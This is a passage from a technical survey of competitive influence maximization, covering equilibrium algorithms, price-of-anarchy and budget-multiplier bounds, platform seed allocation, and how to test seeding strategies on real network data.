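Li and colleagues tested two co-author networks, of 15,233 and 37,154 people, and a network of 2,394,385 Wikipedia users. On each network, they ran two versions of the cascade with 10 to 50 seeds per firm. One algorithm was stable for both firms in five of the six cases. The exception was the smaller co-author network when each link's probability was one divided by the recipient's number of links. GetReal's solution in that case was to use a greedy algorithm with probability 0.582 and a simpler method, based on how many links each person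 has, with probability 0.418.

With two algorithms, GetReal needs step 4 only if each firm prefers the algorithm that its rival isn't using. This case has pure equilibria, in which the firms use different algorithms, but GetReal leaves them out because it considers only pure equilibria in which all firms use the same one. The mixed strategy is for firms that can't agree on who uses which algorithm, like the players on the star under the cancellation rule.

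When both firms used the mix, they won 20% more people than when both used the greedy algorithm, 9% more than when both used the simpler method, and 7% more than when both chose by a fair coin. The last figure is doubtful because, if the mix is an exact equilibrium, the other two figures imply that fair coins would do about 1% better than the mix. The discrepancy may be noise, since the mix's result came from only 50 simulation runs. None of these figures measures what one firm would gain by adopting the mix alone, and against a rival who uses the mix, both algorithms win the same number of people on average.

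GetReal takes less than half a second once it has the payoffs, and a firm can use it with any spread rule it can simulate. But, as in the game with nine methods for picking seeds, its equilibrium guarantees only that neither firm can gain by switching to another algorithm on the menu. If every algorithm on the menu chose v0 on the ring, GetReal would report a stable outcome in which each firm wins 9 people, although either firm could win 11 by switching to v3. On the smaller co-author network, firms that used the same algorithm picked almost the same seeds, and each won only 50% to 59% of what it would have won alone. A firm that computed its own reply to those seeds might do considerably better.

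### Taking turns and learning from play

Another approach lets the players take turns choosing seeds in response to each other's current ones. *Collective Influence Maximization for Multiple Competing Products with an Awareness-to-Influence Model* (Tsaras, Trimponias and colleagues, 2021) applies this to an owner of several competing products, such as a shop that sells many laptops and wants the best total result. In its model, news of each product spreads independently, and people then adopt the one they have heard of that suits them best.

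Tsaras and colleagues treat each product as a player and prove that the result is a *monotone utility game*. In such a game, extra seeds never reduce the total and bring diminishing returns, the players' payoffs add up to no more than the total, and each player earns at least as much as its presence adds to the total. The products start with no seeds, and each in turn chooses an approximate best reply to the products before it. After one round, the total is at least 38.7% of the best possible, minus a correction for customers whom the products take from each other.

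In tests on networks of 1,318 to 2,127,093 users, the bound including this correction was always at least 20%. With 64 products, the method sometimes beat choosing each product's seeds separately by more than 40%. The total rose slightly in the second and third rounds, then levelled off.

A steady total doesn't show that the players have reached an equilibrium, although it suits an owner who cares only about the total. Tsaras and colleagues note that their game may have no pure equilibrium. On the ring, the total is 18 in every round, even though the players keep changing seeds in response to each other. A player also can't simply copy the frequencies of these choices. The players choose v0 to v5 equally often, but choosing each with probability 1/6 wins only about 8.7 people on average against an opponent who chooses a hub.

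*Fictitious play* fixes this for two-player constant-sum games. Each player responds to the average of all the rival's past choices instead of the latest one. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach equilibrium strategies.

Learning algorithms can also learn from simulated contests instead of computing exact replies. Ansari and colleagues describe a 2015 system by Su-Chen Lin, Shou-De Lin and Ming-Syan Chen for campaigns in which the players add seeds over several rounds. It uses *Q-learning*, which estimates the eventual reward of each action in each situation and improves the estimates through experience. Each action is a seeding algorithm designed for a single firm, and the reward is the final lead. Later versions apply what the system learned on one network to another and account for time limits.

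The strategy such a system learns depends on its rival in training. If the rival always seeds v0, the system should learn to choose v3, which loses 7 to 11 against v2. Training two learners against each other avoids this problem, but they may never settle. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) studies players who compete by choosing positions in a space of traits instead of people in a network. Under its assumptions, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which all players do the same thing. Beyond a certain threshold, that equilibrium becomes unstable, and the players can split into groups or move in cycles. The same pattern appeared when learning algorithms played the game, even when they could observe only part of it. A game can therefore have an equilibrium even if learners keep cycling.

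Players with divisible budgets can make small adjustments instead of jumping between seeds. In *When not to target negative ties*, two companies reveal their budgets at the end of each round and use them to plan the next. Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, compute replies for any number of players who keep influencing people's opinions throughout the campaign. They solve a series of linear programs, each making a small change to one player's budget while the others stay fixed. This method finds a reply that small changes can't improve, though a better one may exist. Its results came within 7% of a standard nonlinear solver's, and it was more than ten times faster. Tumu and colleagues contrast their game with one by Christia and colleagues, in which players influence only people's starting opinions and a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

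A campaign that sends new messages every week can also change its targets over time. Mandel and Venel (2020), in *Dynamic competition over social networks*, found that letting players change targets can create a pure equilibrium on networks that have none when each player must keep one target, because a changing plan is harder to counter. This works for opinions that people keep updating, but not for free samples that a firm hands out once.

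### Measuring the gain from the best deviation

All of these methods produce a pair of strategies, s_A and s_B, that anyone can check without knowing how the program found them. A's gain from its best deviation is

max over S of f(S | s_B) − f(s_A | s_B),

and B's gain has the same form. The pair is an equilibrium if both gains are zero. If neither gain is more than ε people, it is an *ε-equilibrium*. On the ring, with both players using the same strategy, the gains are:

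| Strategy | Best deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always v0 | v3 | 2 |
| Each of v0 to v5 with probability 1/6 | Any hub | 1/3 |
| v0 or v2 with probability 1/2 each | None | 0 |

In a constant-sum game, A's strategy guarantees at least the value of the game minus the sum of the most each player could gain by switching strategies while the other's stays fixed. A firm can therefore decide whether a remaining gain of, say, five people is worth another day of computing.

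On a large network, the search for a deviation is also approximate, so it can miss one that exists. Suppose A expects 400 people under the proposed strategies, and a greedy reply wins 410. A can then gain at least 10 by deviating, but greedy's 63% guarantee rules out only replies that win more than about 649. Reports should therefore say which search produced the deviation. It also makes sense to try several searches, including swaps of one seed at a time and seed sets outside the menu or list that the original method used.

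Simulation noise can also make a deviation look profitable when it isn't, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. To avoid this, the checker can choose the deviation with one set of simulated spreads and measure its gain with a new set.

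## Measuring what competition wastes and whom it favours

Suppose a network consists of two separate stars, one of 10 people and one of 4. Each player has one seed, every link is certain to transmit, and a coin flip decides who gets the seed if both players choose the same person. If the players seed different centres, all 14 people end up with a product. But the player in the smaller star gets only 4 people, and would expect 5 by seeding the larger centre too. Both players therefore seed the larger centre, and nobody in the smaller star gets either product.

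The *price of anarchy* measures this kind of waste:

price of anarchy = (largest total adoption possible with the same budgets) / (total adoption in the worst equilibrium).

The total counts both players' adopters. For the two stars, the ratio is 14/10 = 1.4. Goyal and Kearns interpret it as the gain from a hypothetical merger, since a merged firm would place all the seeds where together they reach the most people.

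On the 18-person ring, the price of anarchy is 1, because any choice of seeds reaches everybody and the players compete only over how to divide them. On an 18-person star under the cancellation rule, it is at least 9. The players can reach all 18 people if one seeds the centre and the other a leaf, but in the mixed equilibrium, where both usually pick the centre, they expect to reach slightly less than 2 people between them. Whether there is a general limit on the waste therefore depends on the spread rule.

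### Whether to adopt, and which product

Goyal and Kearns divide each person's decision into two parts. The *switching function* f (not the payoff f(I_A | I_B)) gives the probability that the person adopts either product, based on the fraction of friends who have adopted one. The *selection function* g gives the probability that someone who adopts picks A, based on A's share of the friends who have adopted.

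Suppose a person has 10 friends, of whom three have A and one has B. If f(x) = x, the person adopts something with probability 0.4. If g is also linear, A's chance is 3/4 of that, or 30%, and B's is 10%. Other functions change these figures:

- If f(x) = x², the person adopts with probability 0.16. This f is *convex*, which means that each further friend adds more than the last. It suits a social networking service, which is of little use until many friends have joined.
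- If f(x) = √x, the probability is 0.63. This f is *concave*, so the first friends matter most. It suits televisions, which were useful even to people whose friends had none.
- If g(y) = y²/(y² + (1 − y)²), someone who adopts picks A with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75. Goyal and Kearns call such a g *polarizing* because it favours the product that is already ahead among a person's friends.

The model also needs a schedule for when people decide. If everybody in a connected network keeps reconsidering until they adopt, everybody eventually adopts and no adoptions are lost. Losses are possible only if people stop considering the products at some point, for example at the end of the financial year.

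### Why the waste has a limit

Goyal and Kearns prove that if f is concave and g is linear, the price of anarchy is at most 4 on every network.

**A rival never helps a player.** If a fraction x of a person's friends have adopted A and a fraction y have adopted B, the person adopts A with probability f(x + y) × x/(x + y). Without B, the probability would be f(x). Since f is concave and f(0) = 0, f(x)/x never rises as x grows, so the probability without B is at least as high.

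**Extra seeds never reduce the total.** More adopters among a person's friends can only make that person more likely to adopt something.

Let OPT be the largest possible total.

1. Take the seed sets that reach OPT together. Each would win at least as many people if the other were absent, so one of them, say A's, would reach at least OPT/2 alone.
2. Suppose A switches from its equilibrium seeds to that set, and B stays where it is. The total is then at least OPT/2, so one of the players wins at least OPT/4.
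3. If that player is A, its equilibrium payoff must also be at least OPT/4, or A would gain by switching.
4. If that player is B, its seeds would win at least OPT/4 with no rival. The equilibrium uses the same B seeds, so its total is at least OPT/4 as well.

### Why a slightly convex rule removes the limit

Goyal and Kearns show that a convex f can keep both players in a group where they win fewer people than they could elsewhere. Their example has two separate groups, one of 10 people and one of 100, each with two influential people who can persuade all the others. Each player has one seed. Suppose someone who hears from both influential people always adopts, but someone who hears from only one adopts with probability 0.03. If both players are in the small group, each expects 5 people. A player who moves to the large group alone expects only 1 + 98 × 0.03, or about 4, so both stay. Together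 they win 10 people when they could have won 100, so the ratio is 10. With a linear f, both would choose the large group and the ratio would be 1.

A probability of 0.03 at the halfway point requires a very convex f, but a network with many layers can produce the same effect from a slightly convex f. Suppose everyone in each layer listens to everyone in the layer before, f(x) = x^r, and the two players together have just enough seeds to fill the first layer. If they both use this network, every layer adopts in full. If one player uses it alone, half of the first layer adopts, then (1/2)^r of the second, (1/2)^(r²) of the third, and so on. With r = 1.1, the shares in the first three layers are 50%, 47% and 43%, and the share falls to 1.4% by the twentieth. With r = 1, it would stay at 50% in every layer.

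Now take two such networks, and make the last layer of one much larger than the last layer of the other. If both players are in the smaller network, neither gains by leaving alone as long as the larger last layer is at most

2^(r^(N−1) − 1)

times the size of the smaller one, where N is the number of layers. The price of anarchy can be about as large as this number. With r = 1.1, it is about 35 for 20 layers and nearly 30,000 for 30. For any r above 1, enough layers make it larger than any limit, while for r of 1 or less it never exceeds 4.

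In these examples, the players could avoid the waste by agreeing to move together, since the better outcome is also an equilibrium. In a longer version, published with Hoda Heidari in 2019, Goyal and Kearns prove that this is not always possible. They show that the *price of stability*, which is the largest possible total divided by the total in the best equilibrium, can also be arbitrarily large for any r above 1.

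Their construction gives the players unequal budgets. Suppose A has nine seeds and B has one. One network has a last layer of a million people, far larger than its other layers. Reaching that layer takes all ten seeds in the first layer, because with only nine the spread would almost die out before it got there. Elsewhere, one influential person has slightly more than 100,000 followers.

- If all ten seeds go into the large network, A expects about 900,000 people and B about 100,000.
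- B can do slightly better by seeding the influential person, so it leaves.
- A's nine seeds are now almost useless, so A puts them all on the influential person as well, and wins that person with probability 9/10.

In expectation, A ends up with about 90,000 people and B with about 10,000. Each has lost nine-tenths of what it could have had, but neither would gain by returning to the large network without the other. An agreement would help both players, but B would have a reason to break it.

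### Lowering the limit from 4 to 2

He and Kempe's *Price of Anarchy for the N-Player Competitive Cascade Game* (2013) lowered the upper bound for concave f and linear g to 2, for any number of players. Goyal and Kearns's method gives 2m for m players, which is 20 for ten firms. The improvement comes from diminishing returns in the total, which the earlier proof doesn't use.

Write W(S) for the expected number of people who adopt either product when S is the set of all the players' seeds. Write π_A and π_B for the players' payoffs. A game is a *valid utility game* if it meets three conditions:

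1. W is submodular.
2. Each player's payoff is at least what its presence adds to the total. For A, this means π_A(A, B) ≥ W(A ∪ B) − W(B), where A and B now also stand for the players' seed sets.
3. The payoffs add up to no more than W.

The third condition holds because every adopter belongs to one player. The second holds because B's payoff cannot rise when A enters, so A must win at least the increase in the total.

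For the first condition, He and Kempe treat the two products as one, because the total depends only on who has adopted something, not on which product they have. They make a copy of the network for each step of the schedule, which turns the process into a single-product threshold model. Mossel and Roch proved that in such a model, if each person's decision rule is monotone and has diminishing returns, the total spread has both properties too.

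Let A and B be the seed sets in a pure equilibrium, and let O_A and O_B be the sets that reach OPT together.

1. A doesn't gain by switching to O_A, so π_A(A, B) ≥ π_A(O_A, B).
2. By the second condition, π_A(O_A, B) ≥ W(O_A ∪ B) − W(B).
3. Because W is submodular, adding O_A to the larger set A ∪ B adds no more than adding it to B. So π_A(A, B) ≥ W(A ∪ B ∪ O_A) − W(A ∪ B).
4. The same steps for B give π_B(A, B) ≥ W(A ∪ O_B) − W(A), which is at least W(A ∪ B ∪ O_A ∪ O_B) − W(A ∪ B ∪ O_A).
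5. Add the inequalities from steps 3 and 4. The middle terms cancel, which leaves π_A + π_B ≥ W(A ∪ B ∪ O_A ∪ O_B) − W(A ∪ B).
6. Extra seeds never reduce the total, so the first term on the right is at least OPT. By the third condition, the left side is at most W(A ∪ B). Therefore W(A ∪ B) ≥ OPT − W(A ∪ B), and W(A ∪ B) ≥ OPT/2.

With more players, step 5 has more terms to cancel but gives the same result, so the limit doesn't grow with the number of players. Vetta proved this general result for valid utility games in 2002. Xinran He and David Kempe allow for players who choose the same person by giving each player its own imaginary copy of everyone in the network.

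The limit also covers mixed strategies, which matters because many seeding games have no pure equilibrium. It extends to *coarse equilibria*, in which the players' choices may be correlated and no player would do better on average by switching to one fixed seed set.

He and Kempe show that no bound below 2 holds for every number of players. In their example, N players have one seed each, and the network has a star with N leaves and N isolated people. Everyone seeds the centre, because a 1/N share of the star's N + 1 people is worth slightly more than one person. Together they reach N + 1 people, while the best possible total is 2N, so the ratio is 2N/(N + 1). This is 4/3 for two players and 1.82 for ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of players grows. Two players can do worse than 4/3. If the smaller star in the two-star example had 5 people instead of 4, sharing the larger star's centre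 would still be an equilibrium, and the ratio would be 1.5.

Bharathi, Kempe and Salek used the same kind of argument in 2007 to prove an upper bound of 2 for their cascade with random link delays. Xinran He and David Kempe extended it to a much wider class of decision rules.

The result doesn't extend to every model with diminishing returns for a single product. In threshold models where friends with either product count towards the decision to adopt, one player's seed can help the other, as A's extra seed helped B win u, so the second condition can fail. He and Kempe explain that Goyal and Kearns's model avoids this because people who reconsider decide afresh, so A would have had at least as good a chance without B. He and Kempe also report that the price of anarchy is unbounded in Tzoumas and colleagues' game with fixed thresholds.

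### When a larger budget wins more than its share

A small total loss can still leave one player with very little. Goyal and Kearns measure this with the *budget multiplier*. If A has the larger budget, it is the largest value, over all equilibria, of

(A's payoff / B's payoff) × (B's budget / A's budget).

If A has twice as many seeds as B and wins twice as many people, the value is 1. If A wins four times as many, it is 2.

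If f is concave and g is linear, the multiplier is at most 2 in any equilibrium where the player with the larger budget doesn't randomize.

1. Trace every adoption back to one seed, and let T be the number of people A's seeds would win without B. A wins at most T in equilibrium.
2. A's best L seeds account for at least L/K of T.
3. B could copy those L seeds. It would win each with probability 1/2, and so expect at least half of their people, or T × L/(2K).
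4. B's equilibrium payoff is at least this much, so A wins at most 2K/L times as many people as B.

The limit disappears if g is even slightly polarizing, even though f is still linear and the price of anarchy might not indicate a problem. Goyal and Kearns again use a network with many layers. If A's adopters outnumber B's by two to one in the first layer, a linear g keeps the ratio at two to one in every later layer. If g(y) = y^s/(y^s + (1 − y)^s), the ratio becomes 2^s in the next layer, then 2^(s²), and so on. With s = 1.1, it is about 106 to 1 after 20 more layers.

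This can drive the smaller player out of the large market. Suppose A has three seeds and B has one. The large network has four people in its first layer and, 20 layers later, a million in its last. A separate influential person has 10,000 followers. A places its three seeds in the first layer and wins about 750,000 people. B would expect to win about 3,500 people by competing for one of those seeds, and even fewer by taking the fourth place in the first layer, so it chooses the influential person and wins about 10,000. A has three times as many seeds as B and 75 times as many adopters, so the multiplier is at least 25. Adding layers can make the multiplier arbitrarily large for any s above 1.

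A very convex f can have the same effect whatever g is. Goyal and Kearns construct networks where the products reach a large audience only if every seed is in place. Neither player gains by moving its seeds, even if their current position gives it almost none of the audience. The player with the small share may even have the larger budget.

### What the ratios leave out

These limits cover the worst equilibrium on the worst network, and a typical network may be far from this worst case. Few real markets have 30 layers in which everyone listens to everyone in the layer before. Goyal and Kearns show how much the network matters with a simple example. If the groups of 10 and 100 people were one group of 110 with two influential people, the ratio would be 1 instead of 10 under the same convex f. Estimating the waste on a particular network requires finding its equilibria and its best total, and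 both are hard to compute.

A limit of 2 means that competition wastes at most half of the possible adoptions. The usual waste could be smaller, or even zero.

Goyal and Kearns say that the price of anarchy reflects consumers' losses if people benefit from the products, and He and Kempe likewise assume that society is better off when more people adopt something. That assumption may be reasonable for a useful phone, but not for a rumour or a harmful product. Counting adopters also treats someone who gets an unsuitable product the same as someone who gets the right one. Neither model includes prices. A merged firm might reach all 14 people in the two stars and then charge them more, so a high price of anarchy is not enough to justify a merger.

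Both models also take budgets as given. Goyal and Kearns point out that a large budget multiplier gives firms a reason to spend more on seeds, which might cancel out the advantage. The price of anarchy doesn't include this extra spending.

Recent opinion models need a different measure of waste, because people in them don't adopt a product once and keep it. In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games*, both players put effort into messages that offset each other and change little, and counting adopters wouldn't measure that loss. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders*, one sender's gain is the other's loss, so adding up their payoffs shows no waste. The limits of 2 and 4 don't apply to either model.

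### When a platform assigns the seeds

A social media company knows its network far better than its advertisers do, and could choose the seeds for two competing advertisers. On the two stars, it could seed both centres and toss a coin to decide which advertiser gets which. On average, each advertiser would win 7 people instead of the 5 it wins when they compete.

After the coin toss, however, one advertiser has 10 people and the other has 4, although both paid for one seed. Lu, Bonchi and colleagues, in *The Bang for the Buck* (2013), treat this as a problem of fairness. In their example, Canon buys 20 seeds and wins 400 people, while Nikon buys 30 and wins 300, so Canon gets 20 people per seed and Nikon only 10. They want the platform to choose the seeds that reach the most people in total, then divide them so that the highest average number of adopters per seed for any advertiser is as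 low as possible, which brings the advertisers' averages closer together.

In this threshold model, how the platform divides the seeds among advertisers doesn't affect the total number of people won. Once the platform has chosen all the seeds, each has a fixed value, which is the number of people it would win if the other seeds were removed from the network. An advertiser's payoff is the sum of its seeds' values. Finding the fairest division is NP-hard in general, but for two advertisers a program can do it efficiently if the values are rounded to a chosen precision.

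For larger numbers of advertisers, Lu and colleagues propose a simple rule called Needy Greedy. It goes through the seeds from most to least valuable and gives each one to the advertiser with the fewest adopters so far per seed bought, among those still owed seeds. Suppose two advertisers have bought two seeds each, and the four seeds are worth 9, 6, 5 and 2 adopters. The first advertiser gets the 9, the second gets the 6 and the 5, and the first gets the 2, so both end up with 11 adopters.

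Advertisers may also lie about how many seeds they want. Suppose a platform serves the smallest request first, and the network consists of separate groups of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 people. B asks for two seeds and A wants three. If A asks for three, B gets the groups of 10 and 4, and A gets the remaining 6 people. If A asks for only one, the platform serves A first, and A gets the group of 10.

Borodin and colleagues design rules under which nobody gains by asking for too few seeds. For two advertisers, the platform chooses an order of turns and, at each turn, gives the advertiser the seed that adds most to the total. This guarantees at least half of the best possible total in any order, provided the total has diminishing returns, so the platform can use the order to remove the incentive to lie. It builds the order from those for smaller requests:

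1. To serve requests for a and b seeds, take the order for a − 1 and b and add a turn for A at the end, or take the order for a and b − 1 and add a turn for B.
2. Choose between these at random, with a probability that leaves neither advertiser worse off for having asked for its last seed.

Borodin and colleagues prove that a suitable probability always exists and that the platform needs to randomize among at most three orders for any pair of requests.

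With three or more advertisers, a simpler rule works under two conditions. The total must depend only on which people are seeds, and each advertiser's payoff must depend only on its own seeds and the combined set of seeds its rivals hold. The platform chooses all the seeds greedily and assigns them to advertisers at random, so an advertiser who asked for b of the t seeds expects exactly b/t of the total. Asking for one more seed raises this share and never lowers the total, so an advertiser has no reason to ask for less than it wants. The rule guarantees about 63% of the best total, but with two advertisers, an advertiser can gain by making a false request.

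## Testing a seeding strategy on real networks

A simulation on a real network takes the links from data, but a computer generates the spread. An *observed cascade* is a record of what people passed on, and to whom. Carnes and colleagues' contest among physicists was a simulation. The links came from papers the physicists had written together, but their choices between the two products were simulated.

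Gelper, van der Lans and van Bruggen (2021), in *Competition for Attention in Online Social Networks*, studied observed cascades from 34 advertising campaigns. They started from the fact that people can pay attention to only some of the messages they receive. In the usual cascade models, a link passes on a message with the same probability however many other messages the recipient gets. When attention is limited, every message competes with all the others, including family photos and jokes.

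### Many friends who have few friends

Limited attention makes a seed's friends more useful if they have few other friends to listen to. Gelper and colleagues give each person the score

d + β × (sum of the friend counts of that person's friends),

where d is the person's number of friends and β is estimated from data. If β is negative, well-connected friends lower the score. This is a shortened version of a measure called Bonacich centrality, which also counts longer paths.

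The first of the 34 campaigns, in 2009, promoted a film with an online bowling game. Of the 71,501 people who clicked on a banner, 5,028 (7%) invited friends, and the game reached 188,303 people in total. The other 33 campaigns were Super Bowl advertisements that students at an American university shared in 2010. Their network had 42,858 members, and 3,618 cascades reached an average of 127 people each.

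The estimate of β was negative in both networks, and was about −0.003 among the students. Suppose two students have 70 friends each, but the first one's friends average 50 friends and the second one's average 200. Their scores are 70 − 0.003 × 3,500 = 59.5 and 70 − 0.003 × 14,000 = 28. The fitted model predicts that the first student will reach about 60% more people, other things being equal. The effect was far smaller in the bowling campaign, where the average seed's friends had 252,669 friends between them, which lowered the seed's reach by an estimated 0.3% or so.

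The student data support the attention explanation. In 455,868 cases, a student received an advertisement from a friend and could pass it on. Students with more friends passed it on less often, but friend count no longer had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for how many messages each student usually received.

A person with a high score isn't necessarily a good seed against a particular rival. On the 18-person ring, the hub v0 has six friends, whose friend counts add up to 8, while v3 has two friends, whose counts add up to 12. So v0 scores higher for any negative β, yet v3 is A's best reply when B holds v0. The method also adds the seeds' scores without allowing for overlap, so it can pick two people with the same friends.

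### Chosen seeds against random ones

For the bowling campaign, Gelper and colleagues fitted their model to some of the seeds and used it to rank the rest. Across 100 random splits, the top-ranked 10% reached 4.2 times as many people as a random 10%, and 1.7 times as many as the 10% chosen by a model that used friend counts but not friends' friends.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from information about friends' friends. Another model had the same information but treated the decision to share as unrelated to the reach that followed. The full model's seeds reached 1.8 times as many people as that model's, so this information alone was not enough to beat friend counts.

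These seeds chose to take part. In the bowling campaign they had clicked on a banner, so the "random" seeds were drawn at random from volunteers. People a firm approaches may behave differently, especially if it pays them. Well-connected people were less likely to share the game, but Gelper and colleagues report that Hinz and colleagues found the opposite in a campaign that rewarded sharing with free phone calls.

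There is even less field evidence on how chosen seeds perform against an active rival. The Super Bowl advertisers competed for the same students' attention, but the study doesn't estimate how one advertiser's seeds affected another's reach. In 2021, Gelper and colleagues wrote that researchers had so far used only game theory to study how adoption of one company's product holds back adoption of its competitors' products.

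A direct test would assign chosen seeds to some communities and random seeds to others while a rival ran its own campaign. It would need many seeds because cascades vary widely in size. Reach in the student network had a standard deviation of 330 people. With 100 chosen and 100 random seeds, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 330 × √(2/100), or about 47. For the difference to be two standard errors, the chosen seeds would have to reach about 93 more people each, which is over 70% of the average reach.

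Most claims of a winning strategy rest on simulations. A reader judging such a claim should check, in this order, where the network and its link probabilities came from, how the competitor behaves, how ties are broken, which baselines were used and how large the simulation error is.

### Where the network and its probabilities come from

A researcher who has data on real links usually has to guess how likely each one is to carry influence. If the guess is wrong, the simulated cascades will be the wrong size and the best seeds may change. The results are suspect if small changes in the probabilities change the ranking of strategies, or if the cascades differ greatly in size from those of comparable campaigns. For example, the average seed in the bowling campaign had 145 friends. If each link had worked with probability 10%, as in Carnes and colleagues' simulations, such a seed would have recruited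 about 14 people at the first step alone, whereas the real campaign gained 1.6 people per seed in total.

Data from a real network may not measure influence. In *When not to target negative ties*, Chakraborty, Brede and colleagues use the ratings that Bitcoin traders gave each other, from −10 for total distrust to +10 for complete trust. They assume that traders copy the opinions of people they trust and take the opposite view from people they distrust. But a trader can distrust a seller and still agree with them about other things, such as which phone to buy.

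Their simulation also changes the basic set-up by letting people switch back. It uses a *voter model*, in which each person repeatedly picks a neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's current opinion (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, 2025, *Opinion Dynamics*). People are more likely to pick neighbours they have stronger links to. Each campaign acts as an extra neighbour who never changes sides, and it spends its budget on continuing influence over people instead of on a set of seeds. A campaign's payoff is its share of opinion once the shares have settled.

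Suppose a person has three equally strong links to people who hold opinion A. Two links are friendly and one is hostile. Each campaign spends enough on this person to count as one more link, and the person picks one of the five at random. The two friendly links and A's campaign lead to opinion A, so the person adopts A with probability 3/5. A planner who mistook the hostile link for a friendly one would expect 4/5.

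The Bitcoin network had 4,734 traders, and about 8.6% of its links were hostile. B spent equally on everyone, and A had a quarter of B's budget. A won 35.8% of opinion when it planned as if every link were friendly and 39.1% when it took the hostile links into account. This gain of 3.3 percentage points increased A's share by 9%. The researchers chose this budget ratio because it gave the largest gain, so 9% is a best case for this network.

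Results also depend on how the model assumes spending affects influence. Chakraborty and Stein studied a voter model in which influence doesn't grow in proportion to spending. Careful targeting brought significant gains only under some conditions. In some cases, even ten times the budget barely improved the result.

### Whether the competitor adapts

A strategy can look good because it exploits a fixed competitor's mistake. This shows up as a gain that varies greatly with the competitor's assumed strategy, or disappears when the competitor chooses its seeds in response.

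Chakraborty and colleagues tested three fixed strategies for B on artificial networks of 1,000 people. About a fifth of the links were hostile, and the hostile links belonged mainly to well-connected people. The largest gains from knowing which links were hostile were:

| Whom B spends on | A's largest gain | A's budget / B's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Only people without hostile links | 17.85% | 0.3 |
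| Everyone equally | 10.32% | 0.6 |
| Only people with hostile links | 5.75% | 1 |

In their abstract, the researchers call the gain against an indiscriminate competitor insignificant, which doesn't fit the 10.32% here or the 9% on the Bitcoin network. The gain did fall to zero when everyone had the same number of hostile links, because A then had nobody in particular to avoid, and it was at most about 1% when A had more money than B.

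The researchers then let both players adjust their spending in response to each other, round by round, with only A knowing which links were hostile. With a small budget, A avoided people with hostile links. B responded by moving its money away from those people too, so it benefited from A's knowledge. A won fewer votes than it did when neither player knew about the hostile links.

With more money, A began to spend on people with hostile links, and B followed. At about ten times B's budget, A spent equally on everyone. Above that ratio, A lost votes again by concentrating on people with hostile links, and its knowledge began to help only at about 100 times B's budget. These simulations used networks of 200 people, so the exact ratios may not carry over to a large network. But a planner with private information should test whether its own spending would reveal that information.

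### Saving the budget for the end

When people can switch back, the effect of early spending may have worn off by the day the outcome is measured. *Competitive Influence Maximization in Voter Dynamics* (Cai, Gerding and Brede, 2025) studies when A should start spending if B spends at a steady rate throughout. If A waits, it can spend more per day, but its influence has less time to take effect.

A simplified case shows the trade-off. Suppose people listen only to the two campaigns and reconsider about once a day. B spends 1 unit per person per day for 16 days. A also has 16 units per person and spreads them over the last r days. A then supplies 16/(16 + r) of the influence on those days, and its final share is about

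(16 / (16 + r)) × (1 − e^(−r)).

| Days on which A spends | A's final share |
|---|---|
| 16 | 50% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 1 | 59% |

Friends slow this process down, but Cai and colleagues found similar timing when players with equal budgets competed in simulated networks of 10,000 people. In a contest of 16 time units, A did best by starting at 12.8 if links were very unevenly distributed and at 12.0 if they were more even. People with few links respond quickly to a campaign, so A can start later in a network with many of them. Hubs, the people with many links, respond slowly because a campaign is a small part of what they hear. They matter more in long contests, where A should start slightly earlier in the uneven network than in the more even one. *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics* (2018) likewise found that it is better to spend on people with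 few links in short contests and on hubs in long ones.

Cai and colleagues also let A choose a separate budget and starting time for each person. This helped significantly when A had less money than B, mainly because A could concentrate on people with few links, but it added little otherwise. Spending more on people who strongly resisted A's opinion, and starting earlier with them, helped only if A had a large budget.

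In a contest of 256 time units, A's best plan was to wait until about time 249.5 and then spend at nearly 40 times B's rate, which won it about 97% of the network. B's plan was close to the worst possible, since it spent nearly all its money before A started. A real competitor would also have a reason to wait. When both players choose their starting times in advance, the one with the larger budget usually starts first and the other delays. That result covers only plans with one starting time and steady spending afterwards, so a player might still gain from a more flexible plan.

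Cai and colleagues also ran simulations on five real networks, ranging in size from 219 members of the US Congress to 22,322 Twitter users. Their model has only friendly links, but the Congress data include opposing references and their Wikipedia data include votes against candidates. Such links must either count as friendly or be left out.

Waiting is much riskier if people keep what they adopt. *Polarisation and influence in online social networks* uses the cascade and threshold models to simulate a viral story and a later correction. The later the correction started, the less effective it was, although it stayed competitive in highly segregated networks.

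The timing advice may also depend on how opinions change. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, simulated language-model agents that read each other's written opinions and revised their own. Two campaigns with equal budgets could spend early, steadily or late. None of the nine combinations was a pure equilibrium, although a numerical opinion model with the same timing and targets had one. The test covered only one topic and the agents aren't people, but it shows that spending schedules that are stable in one model can be unstable in another.

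### Whether the tie rule decides the result

If many people hear from both players at once, a strategy's success may depend on the tie rule. The simplest test is to let A win every tie, then let B win every tie, and compare the results. On the ring with B on v0, seed v3 wins 11 people under both rules because no ties occur. Seed v2 is A's best seed if A wins ties, with 12 people, but it wins only 6 if B does.

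A researcher should also report how often both players pick the same person, because if this is common, the rule for shared seeds can affect the result more than the spread does. Voter models avoid ties because people copy one neighbour at a time. They still need a rule for combining two campaigns' spending on the same person, and the choice of rule may change which plan does better.

### Which baselines the strategy beat

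Almost any sensible method beats random seeds, so comparing against them can make an ordinary strategy look impressive. Gelper and colleagues found a 4.2-fold gain over random seeds but a 1.7-fold gain over a model that used friend counts. A fair test should also include choosing the people with the most links, greedy selection that ignores the competitor, and greedy selection with the competitor's seeds in place. Every method needs the same budget and information, because a difference in either could explain the gain.

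The baseline for hostile links is harder to judge. A planner who can't identify them might mistake them for friendly links or not see them at all. Chakraborty and colleagues use the first mistake as their baseline. According to their main text, it loses more votes than the second, but their appendix shows the reverse for the Bitcoin network. If the main text is right, A would gain less than 9% over a planner who left the hostile links out.

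When opinions can change without a campaign, a test also needs runs without one. If support for A rises from 40% to 48% during a campaign but would have risen to 45% anyway, the campaign added only 3 of the 8 points. Nasim and Fay ran such comparisons on eight claims and found that, for some, change that would have happened anyway accounted for a sizeable part of the apparent effect.

### Whether the gain exceeds simulation error

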